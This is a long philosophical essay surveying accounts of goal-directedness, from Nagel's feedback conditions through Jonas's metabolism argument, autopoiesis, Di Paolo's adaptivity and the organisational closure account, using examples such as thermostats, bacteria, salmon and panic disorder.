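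A ball in a bowl seems to meet both conditions, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns if someone knocks it away. Nagel thought it obvious that the ball has no goal, so he added a third condition, which he called orthogonality. The variables that control the outcome must be independent of one another, meaning that the value of one at a given moment does not fix the values of the others by physical law alone.

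The condition excludes a pendulum. If someone pulls the weight aside by an angle θ, gravity accelerates it back along its arc at g sin θ, where g is the acceleration of free fall. This is about 1.7 metres per second squared at 10 degrees and 3.4 at 20 degrees. The correction grows with the disturbance, as it might in a well-designed control system, but the displacement fixes the correction directly, and there is no second part that could have responded differently. The same is true of the ball. In the heating system, by contrast, it is physically possible for the room to be cold while the boiler is off, and the boiler comes on when the room is cold only because a thermostat connects the two.

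The condition matches our intuitions, but it is less clear than it looks, and Okasha calls it somewhat obscure. Once an electrician has connected the thermostat, the temperature fixes the state of the boiler almost as strictly as the angle fixes the pull on a pendulum. The exception is the dead band, where the boiler may be on or off at, say, 20 °C, depending on which limit the room reached last. A defender of Nagel can reply that someone could have wired the thermostat backwards, so that it heated a warm room, but someone could also turn the bowl upside down, so that the ball rolled away from the centre.

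The source of the energy may provide a better distinction. Whoever pushes the ball up the side of the bowl supplies the energy that brings it back. When a draught cools a room, the heat that warms it again comes from the boiler's fuel, not from the draught. In the 1943 paper's terms, the ball and the pendulum are passive and the heating system is active. This test excludes the ball and the pendulum without relying on independent variables, and the thermostat still counts as having a goal.

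### Taylor's objection

In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the 1943 definition of purpose excludes hardly anything, because almost everything ends up in some definite relation to something else. For example, a clock whose battery fails at noon has reached a definite relation to the sun. Taylor thought real purpose requires a desire for some future state and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about.

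Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied with the case of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if it were controlled by mechanical sense organs and controls instead of a human driver. The question has force while the chase goes smoothly, but if the man hides in a house, a human driver might get out and search, or go home ashamed, while a simple tracking device would lose its signal. The two cases therefore differ in behaviour, although a defender of the feedback view could call this a difference in how sophisticated the pursuit is.

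Taylor was right that the definition fails, but the fault is in the phrase "final condition", not in the appeal to feedback. A definition that requires correction excludes the clock, because nothing in the clock corrects a tendency to stop at some other time. Taylor's own alternative requires beliefs, which is too narrow here because a bacterium has none. On his account bacteria have no goals, so being alive is no better a reason for attributing goals than having a thermostat.

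### Missing goals and too many goals

Israel Scheffler raised two problems in 1959 that have proved harder. One is that an object that does not exist cannot provide feedback, yet people have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, as Lee and McShea (2020) recount in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. Nagel's account has related trouble with impossible goals, because it requires that the system be able to reach its goal. For example, when it is −30 °C outside, the thermostat cannot bring the room to 20 °C, but it would be odd to say that it no longer has that goal.

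The natural reply is to drop the claim that the signals come from the goal. A thermostat compares a measured temperature with a setting, and the setting exists whether or not the room ever reaches it. This reply works well for thermostats, but it requires something inside the system that represents the goal, and the body may store no such target for blood glucose. If a stored state does fix the goal, feedback is only one way of reaching it. Ernst Mayr, who grounded goals in evolved programs, similarly held that feedback makes goal-directed processes more precise but is not what makes them goal-directed.

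Scheffler's other problem was that the same behaviour can fit several goals. A cat waiting at a mousehole may be after a mouse, but its waiting could equally well lead its owner to bring it cream. The same problem arises with machines. If someone puts a candle beside the thermostat, the sensor stays warm, the boiler stays off, and the room gets cold. This suggests that the system controls the sensor's temperature, and that the room's temperature normally changes with it.

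One reply, which the candle also illustrates, is that an experimenter can separate two candidate goals by changing one and holding the other steady, as when a lamp is used to find out what plankton track. This fails when the candidates cannot vary independently. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as it warms, so the system keeps the strip at both a certain temperature and a certain curvature, and no ordinary experiment will show that only one of these is the goal. The philosopher Christopher Boorse, whose account Tugby develops, deals with some cases by assigning different goals to different systems. For example, a bird that eats insects contributes to its own survival, and perhaps also to the survival of its species and to a stable insect population. This doesn't help with the metal strip, where there is only one system. But the indeterminacy may be harmless. Okasha,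 who counts it among the reasons why accounts like Nagel's have failed, also says that picking out "the" goal from a chain of causes is probably partly a matter of convention, and this would apply to organisms too.

### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas criticised the 1943 paper on different grounds in 1953. He distinguished between serving a purpose and having one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launched it, but in his view, linking a sensor and a motor in a feedback loop does not make that purpose the torpedo's own. An animal has something at stake in what it does, which Jonas connected with its constant need to metabolise. Nahas agrees that the cybernetic account is incomplete, arguing that a goal has to originate in an agent to whom it belongs and that a theory that starts from artifacts includes no such agent.

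Defenders of feedback have two replies. First, a thing can serve somebody's purpose and also have its own, as a guide dog does, so the fact that engineers build torpedoes for a reason does not show that torpedoes lack goals of their own. Second, critics who speak of an agent, or of something being at stake, are only naming the property that feedback systems supposedly lack. Until someone describes that property independently, the challenge of 1943 remains. *The Teleological Mechanism*, a forum post on the 1943 paper, goes to the opposite extreme from Jonas and says that any active, purposeful system with feedback "cares" about something, including bacteria, many machines, AI, and evolution.

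The replies show that Jonas had not proved that machines lack goals of their own, but they don't show that feedback provides such goals. Turning a thermostat's dial from 20 °C to 12 °C gives it a new goal and can reverse what it was doing, yet the device works as well as before. Feedback explains how a system approaches a state, but not why that state should count as good or bad from the system's own point of view, or whether the system has a point of view at all. Someone who uses "goal" to mean only a state that behaviour is directed at can accept this and still say that the thermostat has one.

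### Fields

A newer account, by the biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock, focuses on the surroundings rather than the device. They hold that a goal-directed thing, whether an organism or an artifact, moves inside a larger "field" that guides it. For a bacterium the field is the gradient of food around it, for a torpedo it is the sound of the ship, and for someone groping for a light switch it is the shape of the wall. Wherever the thing strays, it is still in the field, which directs it back.

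The account has led to measurements of goal-directedness. Lee and McShea define persistence as how much more likely than chance a thing is to move toward the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity as how much its path lengthens, compared with a perfectly directed path, when it starts further away. They applied both measures to *E. coli* swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following heat. They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two components that are partly independent. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, similarly warn against sorting things into two categories when little is gained by it. However, the measures cannot show which things have goals. Lee and McShea set no cut-off, and they say the measures apply to systems that people already agree are goal-directed.

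A bacterium without working receptors would wander at random in the same gradient that guides a normal one, so the field can't be sufficient. The difference between the two bacteria is inside them. Lee and McShea claim only that the field is a necessary part of the structure. Even that is doubtful for the search for the Grail, since the Grail sends out no signal. McShea answers that a person's wants act as a field for that person's smaller thoughts and actions, but this makes "external" mean external to the action rather than to the agent.

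### Levin's scale

Michael Levin, the biologist whose laboratory surveyed definitions of life, places systems on a scale by what it takes to change their behaviour. Changing what a mechanical clock does requires altering its parts, while a thermostat needs only a new set point. Rewards can change a dog's behaviour, and a person may respond to reasons. Levin also compares systems by the size, in space and time, of the largest goal they can pursue. A bacterium whose goal concerns the sugar concentration over the next few seconds therefore ranks far below a human planning for the next century.

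Levin's best evidence comes from flatworms, which can regrow missing parts. His group briefly exposed cut flatworms to a chemical that blocks electrical communication between cells, and some grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut these worms again in plain water, they continued to regrow two heads, although their genes had not changed. Levin interprets this as a change to a stored set point for the shape of the body. The result shows that something other than the DNA sequence carries information about the shape, and that an experimenter can change this information without redesigning the animal. It does not show whether the tissue compares this information with its current state, as a thermostat compares its set point with the temperature.

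Levin and Okasha disagree most about whether goal-directed processes form a natural kind. Okasha doubts that they do, because a biologist who finds out how a tadpole becomes a frog learns nothing about how a salmon finds its stream. Levin expects that the biologist will learn something, and that the methods of control engineering and behavioural science will carry over from one case to the other. If those methods continue to produce experiments like the one on flatworms, that will be a reason to group the cases together, but it will not show that every item on the scale has a goal in more than the thermostat's sense.

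### Powers, and the water cycle as a test

Tugby thinks that mechanical accounts such as Nagel's leave out something basic. He suggests that goals depend on powers, which are properties directed at an effect whether or not it occurs. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and physicists often define mass by how it makes things attract one another and resist acceleration. If powers are real, then being directed at something that never happens is ordinary, and missing goals are much less puzzling.

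Tugby also says that the water cycle might well be a goal-directed system, which makes it a convenient test of whether these accounts are too broad. Water evaporates from the sea, condenses, falls as rain, and runs back. The cycle has a kind of negative feedback. When more vapour enters the air, more condenses and falls, so the amount in the atmosphere stays within a fairly narrow range even though the cycle replaces all of it about every nine days.

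- The 1943 classification can exclude the cycle as passive, because the energy comes from the sun. The forum post does list water among the things that don't care. But a plant also runs on sunlight, and it escapes only because it stores the energy before using it.
- Nagel's independence condition excludes it more directly. The temperature and the amount of vapour fix how much water condenses, just as the angle of a pendulum fixes the pull on it.
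- The field account has more trouble. Gravity and the slope of the land guide rainwater toward the sea from many starting points, and the water flows around obstacles. By the two measures it would score well, except where it collects in a hollow.
- Levin's scale has room for the cycle at the bottom, and he has suggested that even very simple physical systems may belong there.
- For Tugby, the danger is that every power has an end. Salt has the power to dissolve, so an account of goals needs some way of telling the goal of a whole system from the many things its parts are disposed to do.

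A defender of the broader accounts can accept that the water cycle has a minimal kind of goal. That position is consistent and fits well with the idea that goals come in degrees, but it means we learn very little about a thing from the fact that it has a goal. People who ask whether a machine has goals usually want to know whether it resembles an animal in some important way, and they can't find that out from a sense of "goal" that also covers the water cycle. The narrower accounts attribute a goal to the thermostat but not to the water cycle, though the thermostat can fail only by the standards of whoever set the dial.

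## The view that only a being that must keep itself alive has goals

Hans Jonas thought that an organism, unlike a thermostat or a torpedo, has standards of its own because it must metabolise to continue existing. On this view, a being has goals only if it must act to keep itself alive, because otherwise it has nothing to lose.

### Jonas's argument from metabolism

Jonas set out the argument in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), but its central idea already appears in his *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, where he described life as an organising form "which has itself for a goal".

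Jonas starts from the fact that organisms replace their matter. A rock consists of nearly the same atoms from one year to the next, while an animal replaces many of its atoms and remains the same animal. An organism is therefore a form that lasts by taking in and expelling matter, rather than any particular collection of matter. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) quotes Jonas's remark that if an organism ever became the same as the sum of its matter, it would have ceased to live.

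The second premise is that the organism does this for itself. A fountain also keeps its shape while water passes through it, but the shape comes from a pump and pipes that the water did not make. An organism's metabolism builds the body that carries it out, so Jonas calls the organism's existence its own achievement.

Third, anything that exists only through its own activity can stop existing. An organism must get matter and energy from its surroundings, which may not supply them. Jonas calls this condition "needful freedom". Unlike a rock, which is tied to its particular matter and needs nothing, an organism is free of any particular matter but always needs some.

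Jonas concludes that things matter to the organism. Food is good and poison is bad from its own point of view, and it acts in order to stay alive. He thinks this is true of even the simplest cell, and that value first arose in the universe because living things can die.

A biochemist could accept the first three premises with small corrections, such as an exception for dormant spores. The conclusion also attributes a point of view to the organism, which Jonas supports with a thought experiment. *Why organisms are more than machines*, by the physicist Frank, retells it. A God knows the position and velocity of every particle and can calculate its path. Jonas argued that this God could not tell a living body from a fresh corpse, because being alive is not a feature of any momentary state. He held that "life can be known only by life", and that people can tell the difference because they are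 alive themselves.

Jonas's thought experiment proves less than he wanted. A God who can calculate the paths of particles could also notice that some patterns, unlike corpses, rebuild themselves out of new matter. Such a God might still not know what it feels like to be alive, but that is no evidence that a bacterium feels anything.

Jonas had a better answer to the worry that he had reduced everything to survival. An organism aims to continue a particular form of activity, not to be durable. The question, he wrote, is "duration of what?" If lasting a long time were the aim, life would be a poor way of achieving it, because rocks last much longer.

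### Autopoiesis without purposes

In the early 1970s two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, developed a definition of life that resembles Jonas's description, independently of Jonas. They called a living system autopoietic, from the Greek for "self-producing". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make and break down components, which in turn continuously regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit in the space where it exists.

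A cell is the standard example. Its metabolism makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's ingredients from drifting apart. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, illustrated the idea with a minimal computer model. A catalyst on a grid turns pairs of substrate particles into links, which join into a closed chain around the catalyst. Substrate can pass through the chain, but the catalyst and loose links cannot. Links occasionally decay, and new ones formed inside can fill the gaps.

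Maturana and Varela did not think that this gave a cell any goals. They called living systems "purposeless" machines, using "machine" to mean only something whose workings follow from its organisation. García-Valdecasas (2021) explains in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that they separated two levels of description. At the operational level there are only chemical processes, each causing the next. Purposes and functions belong to a second level, where an observer relates those processes to some wider context. It is useful for a biologist to say that the membrane is there to hold the cell together, but the cell would work the same way if nobody said it.

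The definition does seem to leave purposes out. The behaviour of the 1974 model can be explained without any aim, since the chain closes and reopens according to fixed rules about neighbouring particles. If meeting the definition were enough for having a purpose, a few dozen particles on a simulated grid would have one. A defender could reply that a simulated chain does not really produce itself, but then the basis for attributing a purpose would be real metabolism, as Jonas thought.

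### How Varela brought purpose back

Varela later changed his mind. In a paper published after his death in 2001, he and the philosopher Andreas Weber used Jonas to argue that autopoiesis involves intrinsic purposiveness. Their central claim is that "self-production is already and inevitably a self-affirmation". On this view, a system that makes itself thereby has the basic purpose of maintaining its identity, and a second purpose of making sense of its surroundings in light of the first.

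Weber and Varela therefore distinguish an organism's environment, meaning the physical influences on it, from its world, meaning those influences as they bear on its continued existence. Sugar molecules, for example, can form a gradient and cross a membrane whether or not anything eats them, but in Varela's view they are food only for a cell whose metabolism can use them.

The philosopher Evan Thompson developed this approach, known as enactivism, in *Mind in Life* (2007). He held that autopoiesis explains in naturalistic terms what Kant had found in the tree, an organisation that produces itself. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, describe how he extended this account from metabolism to behaviour. An animal's movements change what it senses, which in turn changes how it moves. Thompson argued that this loop creates a "sensorimotor self", just as the loop of metabolism and membrane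 creates a bodily self. On this view, a cash machine has neither kind of self because its instructions come from outside.

The argument is less secure when extended to multicellular organisms. Weber and Varela admit that such an organism is not autopoietic in its own right, and say that it inherits its autonomy through its nervous system. That helps with dogs but not with trees, which have no nervous system, and Kant's own example of a natural purpose was a tree.

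García-Valdecasas objects that the definition is also too broad, because autocatalytic reactions can meet it without having ends. These reactions produce the substances that speed them up, so they sustain themselves as long as the ingredients last. An autocatalytic reaction in a beaker probably doesn't meet the definition, because it makes no boundary, but chemists have made tiny droplets that catalyse the production of their own surface molecules. It is hard to see what goal such a droplet would have.

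### Better and worse

The most influential criticism came from within enactivism. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) objected that autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a system either maintains its organisation or disintegrates. The definition does not distinguish between doing well and doing badly while the system maintains itself. Having a goal requires that distinction, because an animal can be closer to or further from what it is pursuing.

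Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bacterium must keep its energy reserve between 20 and 100 units, has 50 units now, and uses 2 a minute on upkeep. In poor water it takes in 1 unit a minute, so the reserve falls by 1 a minute and reaches the lower limit in half an hour. In rich water it takes in 3 units a minute, so the reserve rises. In both cases the cell is intact and its processes are producing its components. The definition of autopoiesis therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases, even though the cell in poor water will soon die.

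Di Paolo therefore added a condition called adaptivity. A system's range of viability is the range of states in which it can survive. An adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances, distinguish tendencies that carry it toward the edge of that range from tendencies that carry it away, and it acts to turn the first kind into the second. In the example, an adaptive cell might tumble more often while its reserve is falling and less often while it is rising. Runs that take it into richer water then last longer, and with luck the reserve recovers well before it reaches 20. If the reserve keeps climbing toward 100, the cell has to take in less. A cell that isn't adaptive swims the same way whether its reserve is rising or falling, so its survival depends on where it happens to go.

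This is stricter than what Ashby built into the homeostat. His machine changed its connections only after a magnet had gone outside its limits, and an organism that waited that long would often be dead. Ashby also chose the homeostat's limits, whereas the bacterium's follow from what its metabolism needs to continue. Nobody could set the bacterium's lower limit to zero without making the cell work less well. This difference in where the limits come from supports Jonas's view most, because it explains how there could be a standard that nobody set.

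Adaptivity is less clearly needed for things to be good or bad for a system than for the system to have goals. A passive cell drifting in poor water is starving, and one could say that this is bad for it, as drought is bad for a seedling that can do nothing about it. But goals concern what behaviour is directed at, and the passive cell behaves the same way whatever happens to its reserve. Adaptivity would make the cell's behaviour depend on its condition.

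Andringa, Van Den Bosch and Wijermans (2015) point out in *Cognition from life* that Di Paolo's definition requires a system to distinguish tendencies only when it is close enough to the edge of viability. The definition therefore describes coping with danger but not what a healthy animal does when it explores or plays. They propose a second mode of activity that makes urgent needs less likely to arise, as when a squirrel stores nuts in autumn. Enactivists sometimes go further and add "flourishing" to continued existence as a norm, but the limits of viability don't determine what flourishing is, so it would need a separate justification.

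### Chemotaxis with and without metabolism

Enactivists often use chemotaxis as their simplest example of purposeful behaviour, but the best-known experiments on it pose a difficulty for their view. Julius Adler's *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969) showed that *E. coli* does not need to metabolise a chemical to swim toward it. Mutants that could not use the sugar galactose still gathered around it. Normal cells swam toward some similar molecules that they could not use, and ignored some chemicals that they could use as food. The receptors respond to a molecule's shape, whether or not the cell can use the molecule as food.

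If the cell's energy reserve has no effect on this behaviour, the behaviour is not adaptive in Di Paolo's sense. The cell swims up a gradient of useless molecules while it starves. A defender of the metabolic view can call this a mistake by the standard that metabolism supplies. But the behaviour does not respond to that standard, and the usual explanation of why the receptors detect those molecules is selection, since ancestors that swam toward them tended to find food.

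In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) simulated a very simple cell whose metabolism makes more of its own catalyst from resources in the surroundings. The state of this metabolism controls how often the cell tumbles, and the cell has no separate receptors for particular chemicals. The simulated cells moved toward resources that their metabolism could use and away from a substance that inhibited it.

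A cell with dedicated receptors can detect a chemical without using any of it, but it needs a suitable receptor for each group of chemicals, and a molecule of the right shape can trigger the wrong response. A cell that responds to its own metabolism can react appropriately to a food or poison that none of its ancestors met, provided the effect on its metabolism is quick enough. Real bacteria do something like both. In addition to its dedicated receptors, *E. coli* has a receptor called Aer, which responds to changes in the chain of reactions that supplies the cell with energy and helps it find suitable concentrations of oxygen.

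The model was meant as a proof of concept, and it shows that even a very simple metabolism can steer behaviour. It does not settle whether anything matters to such a cell. Still, it turns a philosophical difference into one that experimenters can look for. They can give a bacterium a chemical that it detects but cannot use, or stop it from using one that it normally eats, and see whether its swimming changes.

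### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) combines these ideas into three conditions that define an agent, a system that acts rather than merely having things happen to it.

- **Individuality.** The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings by its own activity. A cell does this by making and maintaining its membrane, while it takes an observer to decide whether a thermostat includes the boiler.
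- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system must be a source of its interaction with the environment, by adjusting how the two affect each other. A person walking downhill meets this condition, but a person falling downhill does not.
- **Normativity.** The system must regulate the interaction according to a norm that it can meet or fail to meet. A tremor comes from the patient's own body, but the patient is not trying to do anything by it.

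They define an agent, in a summary that Andringa and colleagues quote, as an autonomous organisation that "adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment" and helps to sustain itself as a result. A bacterium whose metabolism steers its swimming meets all three conditions. A torpedo meets the asymmetry condition, since it uses its own fuel to turn toward a ship, but it doesn't produce itself, and the navy set the norm it follows. Researchers have since applied the same conditions to language models.

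The asymmetry condition is hard to reconcile with one of Thompson's arguments. To support his sensorimotor loop, he quotes the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who said that when an organism and its surroundings affect each other, it is impossible to say which acted first. If so, it may seem arbitrary to call the organism the source. The best reply is that the condition concerns control rather than which acted first. When a bacterium changes its tumbling in response to sugar, the sugar doesn't adjust itself to reach the bacterium.

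The normativity condition requires that the system have a norm, so it cannot show that metabolism gives rise to norms. The definition helps sort cases once someone has accepted that self-maintenance provides norms, but the argument for that claim still has to come from Jonas.

### From being able to perish to having a goal

Villalobos and Ward use a candle flame to question the inference that if a thing must do something to keep existing, and does it, then it does it for the sake of existing. The flame's heat keeps it burning, and it goes out if the wax or oxygen runs out. But nobody thinks it consumes the wax in order to preserve itself, so the inference is invalid.

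Enactivists can answer that a flame makes no boundary and does nothing to correct its own decline. Both points are true and are good reasons to treat flames and bacteria differently. But they also mean that being able to perish is not enough to give something a goal. The enactivist argument depends mainly on self-production and adaptive regulation, and mortality is at most one condition among several.

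Critics suspect that Jonas's argument relies on two senses of the word "need". A flame needs oxygen in the sense that it goes out without it. A thirsty child needs water in a further sense, because going without is bad for the child. Jonas's premises establish need in the first sense, but his conclusion uses the second. "Concern" and "self-affirmation" carry the same risk, because they already imply a point of view when used to describe the chemistry. Barrett finds that Weber and Varela's paper is ambiguous about the nature of value, and that the later work on adaptivity and agency does not remove the ambiguity.

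Villalobos and Ward make the point by comparing enactivism with Maturana's position. Both sides accept the same account of how organisms and environments affect each other, but Maturana treated living things as having no goals or norms, like other natural phenomena. The account therefore can't justify enactivists in attributing goals and norms to organisms. Villalobos and Ward don't claim to have shown that organisms lack purposes, and they allow that enactivists might find another justification.

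Jonas argues from our own experience of being alive. We are organisms that experience ourselves as wanting things and struggling to get them, so he thinks it would be arbitrary to assume that other organisms have nothing of the kind. Weber and Varela even say that we get our idea of causation from the effort of pushing against things, so a science that uses causes cannot dismiss purposes as an illusion. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that purposes are unreal everywhere, but it gives little support for purposes in bacteria, because wanting might depend on having a brain.

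According to García-Valdecasas, Di Paolo instead holds that the theory should derive notions such as sense-making from purely descriptive ones, without assuming purposes at the start. The definition of adaptivity uses only limits, tendencies and regulation, all of which a researcher can measure. If "concern" just means that a system regulates itself in relation to limits set by its own organisation, then attributing concern to it does not assume a purpose.

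This reply works, but its conclusion is more modest than Jonas's. A bacterium has a goal in the sense that its behaviour is directed at staying within limits that nobody else chose for it. That is more than a thermostat has, but it doesn't imply any inner life. The reply also brings the view closer to the feedback view than Jonas supposed, since the bacterium is still correcting departures from a range. Metabolism adds a reason why that range should be the one that counts.

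Even if metabolism is enough for some goals, it may not be necessary for all of them. Nahas argues that an agent pursues a way of life, in which many activities fit together over its life cycle. Staying alive is part of this, but a salmon that dies after spawning has not obviously failed at anything, and a hunger striker may knowingly risk death for a political cause. Jonas could say that such goals grew out of the goal of staying alive, and that no animal would want anything if its ancestors had not needed to eat. That may well be how wanting began on Earth, but it does not follow that a being that had never needed to eat could not want anything.

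## The view that goals come from self-maintaining organisation

Defenders of the organisational account agree with Jonas that an organism's goals come from how it maintains itself, but they want to describe this without words such as "concern", which already imply a point of view. They hold that a system has a goal of its own when its parts form a loop in which each helps maintain others, and that the goal is to keep the loop going. Loops of cause and effect are common in nature, so they must specify which kind gives a system goals.

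### Constraints and closure

The basic concept in this view is the constraint, a material structure that makes a process possible by limiting how it can turn out, and that the process does not alter while it is going on. Whether something is a constraint therefore depends on the time scale. Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio published this standard definition in 2015, and *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich, 2024) restates it.

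Blood vessels are a good example. Without them, blood leaving the heart would spread into the surrounding tissue instead of reaching the brain and legs. At rest, the heart pumps roughly the body's whole volume of blood around the circuit in a minute. The vessels stretch a little with each beat and spring back, so they are much the same at the end of that minute as at the beginning. On that timescale they are a constraint on the flow of blood. Over years, though, the body replaces cells that die in the vessel walls, and exercise makes muscles grow new capillaries. On this longer timescale the vessels are a product of other processes, which depend on constraints of their own.

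One constraint depends on another if the second acts on a process that produces or repairs the first. In a closure of constraints, each constraint depends in this way on another, which in turn depends on the first, either directly or through further constraints. A simplified example has three constraints: the arteries that supply the heart muscle, the heart itself, and the ribosomes that assemble proteins inside the heart's cells. The arteries depend on the heart because the cells in their walls need the blood it pumps to repair themselves. The heart depends on the ribosomes to replace its worn-out proteins. The ribosomes depend on the arteries, which bring in the materials for making new ribosomes.

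The set is closed in the sense that its members depend on one another in a circle, but matter and energy still have to come from outside. In 1991 the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen drew a similar distinction between the materials of a reaction, which an organism can take from its surroundings, and the enzymes that speed it up, which the organism has to make itself.

Unlike a heat engine, an organism uses some of the work it does to rebuild the structures that allow it to do work. The engine needs a cylinder and a piston to get work out of burning fuel, which in the open would mostly just warm the air, but it does not use that work to build cylinders.

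### From closure to goals, norms and functions

Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, derive a goal, a norm and a set of functions from closure. Explaining something by its end means saying that it exists because of what it does. A heart still exists partly because it has been pumping blood, and the organisation as a whole still exists partly because of its own past activity. Mossio and Bich therefore identify the organisation's goal with its own conditions of existence, which its activity helps to maintain. A knife has only an extrinsic end, because cutting does not help keep the knife in existence.

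The norm follows from the goal, because a closed organisation must behave in certain ways to keep existing, and its activity succeeds or fails by whether it meets those conditions. Functions come from the division of labour in the loop, where each constraint's function is its distinct contribution. The heart's function is to pump blood, because the other constraints depend on the pumping. Its thumping noise is not a function, because nothing in the loop depends on it. A part can have a function in this sense whatever its evolutionary history.

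Kant required that an organism's parts depend on the whole and that they produce one another. He could make sense of the first requirement only by supposing an idea of the whole, like the one in a watchmaker's mind. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, the organisational account relies entirely on the second, so it does not have to suppose such an idea.

The step from goal to norm is doubtful. "It must pump blood or it will stop existing" only describes what would happen. It gives a standard only if ceasing to exist counts as a failure, and critics found the same gap in Jonas's argument. García-Valdecasas similarly objects that closure does not identify anyone who benefits from the activity. Mossio and Bich could answer that the organisation itself benefits, but this assumes that persisting is good for it. Still, like Jonas's view, the derivation explains how there could be a standard that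 nobody set.

### Flames, hurricanes and cells

The water cycle, which was a problem for some of the feedback accounts, is fairly easy to exclude on this view. Each stage of the cycle turns into the next. The slope of the ground, which the cycle did not make, directs the water. Mossio and Bich point out that the cycle would exist even if rivers did not cut their own beds.

A bacterium clearly passes the test, because its ribosomes, enzymes and membrane would not last long without one another.

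Flames and hurricanes are dissipative structures, patterns that form by themselves when energy flows through matter and that disappear when the flow stops. They help maintain themselves, as a candle flame does with its heat. But each involves at most one constraint, the pattern itself, so it lacks a set of constraints that depend on one another. Mossio and Bich conclude that the parts of a flame have no functions.

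Mossio and Bich accept that a flame has an intrinsic end, in a minimal sense, if its pattern constrains the matter in it. Researchers disagree over whether it does or whether outside conditions, such as the candle and the air, determine everything that happens. Mossio and Bich's version of the account therefore distinguishes cells from flames by their functions, but not clearly by their goals.

Bich later treated this as a defect and argued that goals require regulation as well as closure. A cell regulates itself with second-order constraints, which respond to conditions inside or outside the cell by changing what other constraints do. This lets it make more ATP when it is short of energy, and make many of its proteins only when it needs them. Some enzymes called kinases, for instance, switch metabolic enzymes on or off when a signal molecule is present. A flame has no second constraint to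 regulate the first, so it has no goals. Ecosystems may achieve closure, but nobody has shown that they regulate themselves in this way.

Requiring regulation excludes flames, but there is also an independent reason for it, which is that a real cell that ran all its reactions at once would not survive. Regulation also allows for mistakes. In the original account a system either maintained itself or did not, whereas a regulated cell can switch on the wrong enzyme and then correct the error. Di Paolo added adaptivity to autopoiesis for much the same reason. The drawback is that closure alone no longer gives a system goals in the full sense, and something close to feedback control becomes necessary again.

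### Reproduction that kills the parent

Pacific salmon are a harder case because they destroy their own organisation at the end of their lives. A sockeye salmon stops eating around the time it enters fresh water. It swims upstream on its reserves, uses what remains to produce eggs or sperm and to spawn, and dies within weeks as its tissues break down. If its only goal were to maintain itself, it would be failing badly by its own standard. A female's ovaries, which grow by drawing on the rest of her body, would have no function.

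Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Alvaro Moreno replied to this kind of objection in 2011. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, illustrates their reply with a bee's sting, which has a function although it does not help to maintain itself. They hold that every function contributes to a self-maintaining system, which is the individual animal in the case of the heart but includes a lineage of organisms in the case of the sting. On this view, the salmon's ovaries help to maintain an organisation that existed before the fish hatched and continues in its young.

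The reply works best for bacteria. When a bacterium divides, the daughter cells inherit a running metabolism, so the closure never lapses. A salmon's egg is also a living cell with a working metabolism, but it has no heart, gills or liver, and the loop of these organs that kept the parent alive ends when the parent dies. The young fish also has two parents, and it is not obvious how it could continue two separate organisations.

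The norm, which Mossio and Bich derived from the fact that the organisation would otherwise stop existing, changes too. One sockeye's failure to spawn hardly threatens the population, since in a stable population about two of a female's few thousand eggs survive to breed. The norm would have to concern the fish's own line of descent, and it is then unclear why continuing that line should be the goal of a fish that does not survive to be part of it.

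Taking the lineage as the relevant system also brings the account closer to its main rival, the evolutionary account of purpose. Mossio and Bich list this choice of system as one of the features that distinguish evolutionary accounts from their own. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued in 2016 that the organisational account of function is really a historical account, and Mossio and Saborido published a reply.

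Garson thinks the account is better stated as saying that a trait has a function if what it does helps that very trait to persist or helps traits of the same kind to multiply. This seems right, because a trait can do either without the other. A mule's heart helps only with persistence, and a spawning salmon's ovaries help only with multiplication. Reproduction is then a second, independent source of functions and goals, but not a requirement for them, since a mule has goals without reproducing. Defenders of the account would still have to say what the two ways of having a function have in common. One possibility is that natural selection can favour both kinds of trait.

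### Garson's criticism

Garson's main objection is that the organisational account attributes functions too freely. The problem goes back to an example Christopher Boorse used in 1976 against an earlier theory. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks out scientists, but that is not its function. According to Garson, *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) deals with candle flames and similar cases by requiring that different parts of the system contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

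Garson argues that panic disorder meets this requirement. Suppose someone feels lightheaded in a yoga class, mistakes the feeling for a heart attack, and becomes frightened enough to have a panic attack. Afterwards they pay closer attention to bodily sensations, so they notice more of them, and they avoid yoga, so they never find out that it was harmless. The vigilance, the false belief and the attacks play different parts, and together they keep the disorder going. Yet clinicians regard panic disorder as a dysfunction, and it would be odd to say that panic attacks have the function of making people vigilant.

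A defender could count only contributions to the whole organism's survival or reproduction as functions. Garson replies that this would defeat the purpose of a general theory of organisation, whose supporters also want to attribute functions to parts of ecosystems. A defender could also argue that something harmful can have functions, as the parts of a tumour do. Garson agrees about tumours, but he thinks their parts have functions because cancer cells undergo selection, which can produce resistance to new treatments. He sees no comparable selection in panic disorder.

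Bich's requirement of regulation is a more promising defence, because no part of panic disorder obviously has the job of adjusting the other parts to keep the disorder going. Without that requirement, panic disorder is a serious problem for goals as well as functions. Mossio and Bich derive both from closure, so if the parts of the disorder form a closed set, then by their account the disorder should have the goal of continuing. That is even less plausible than its parts having functions.

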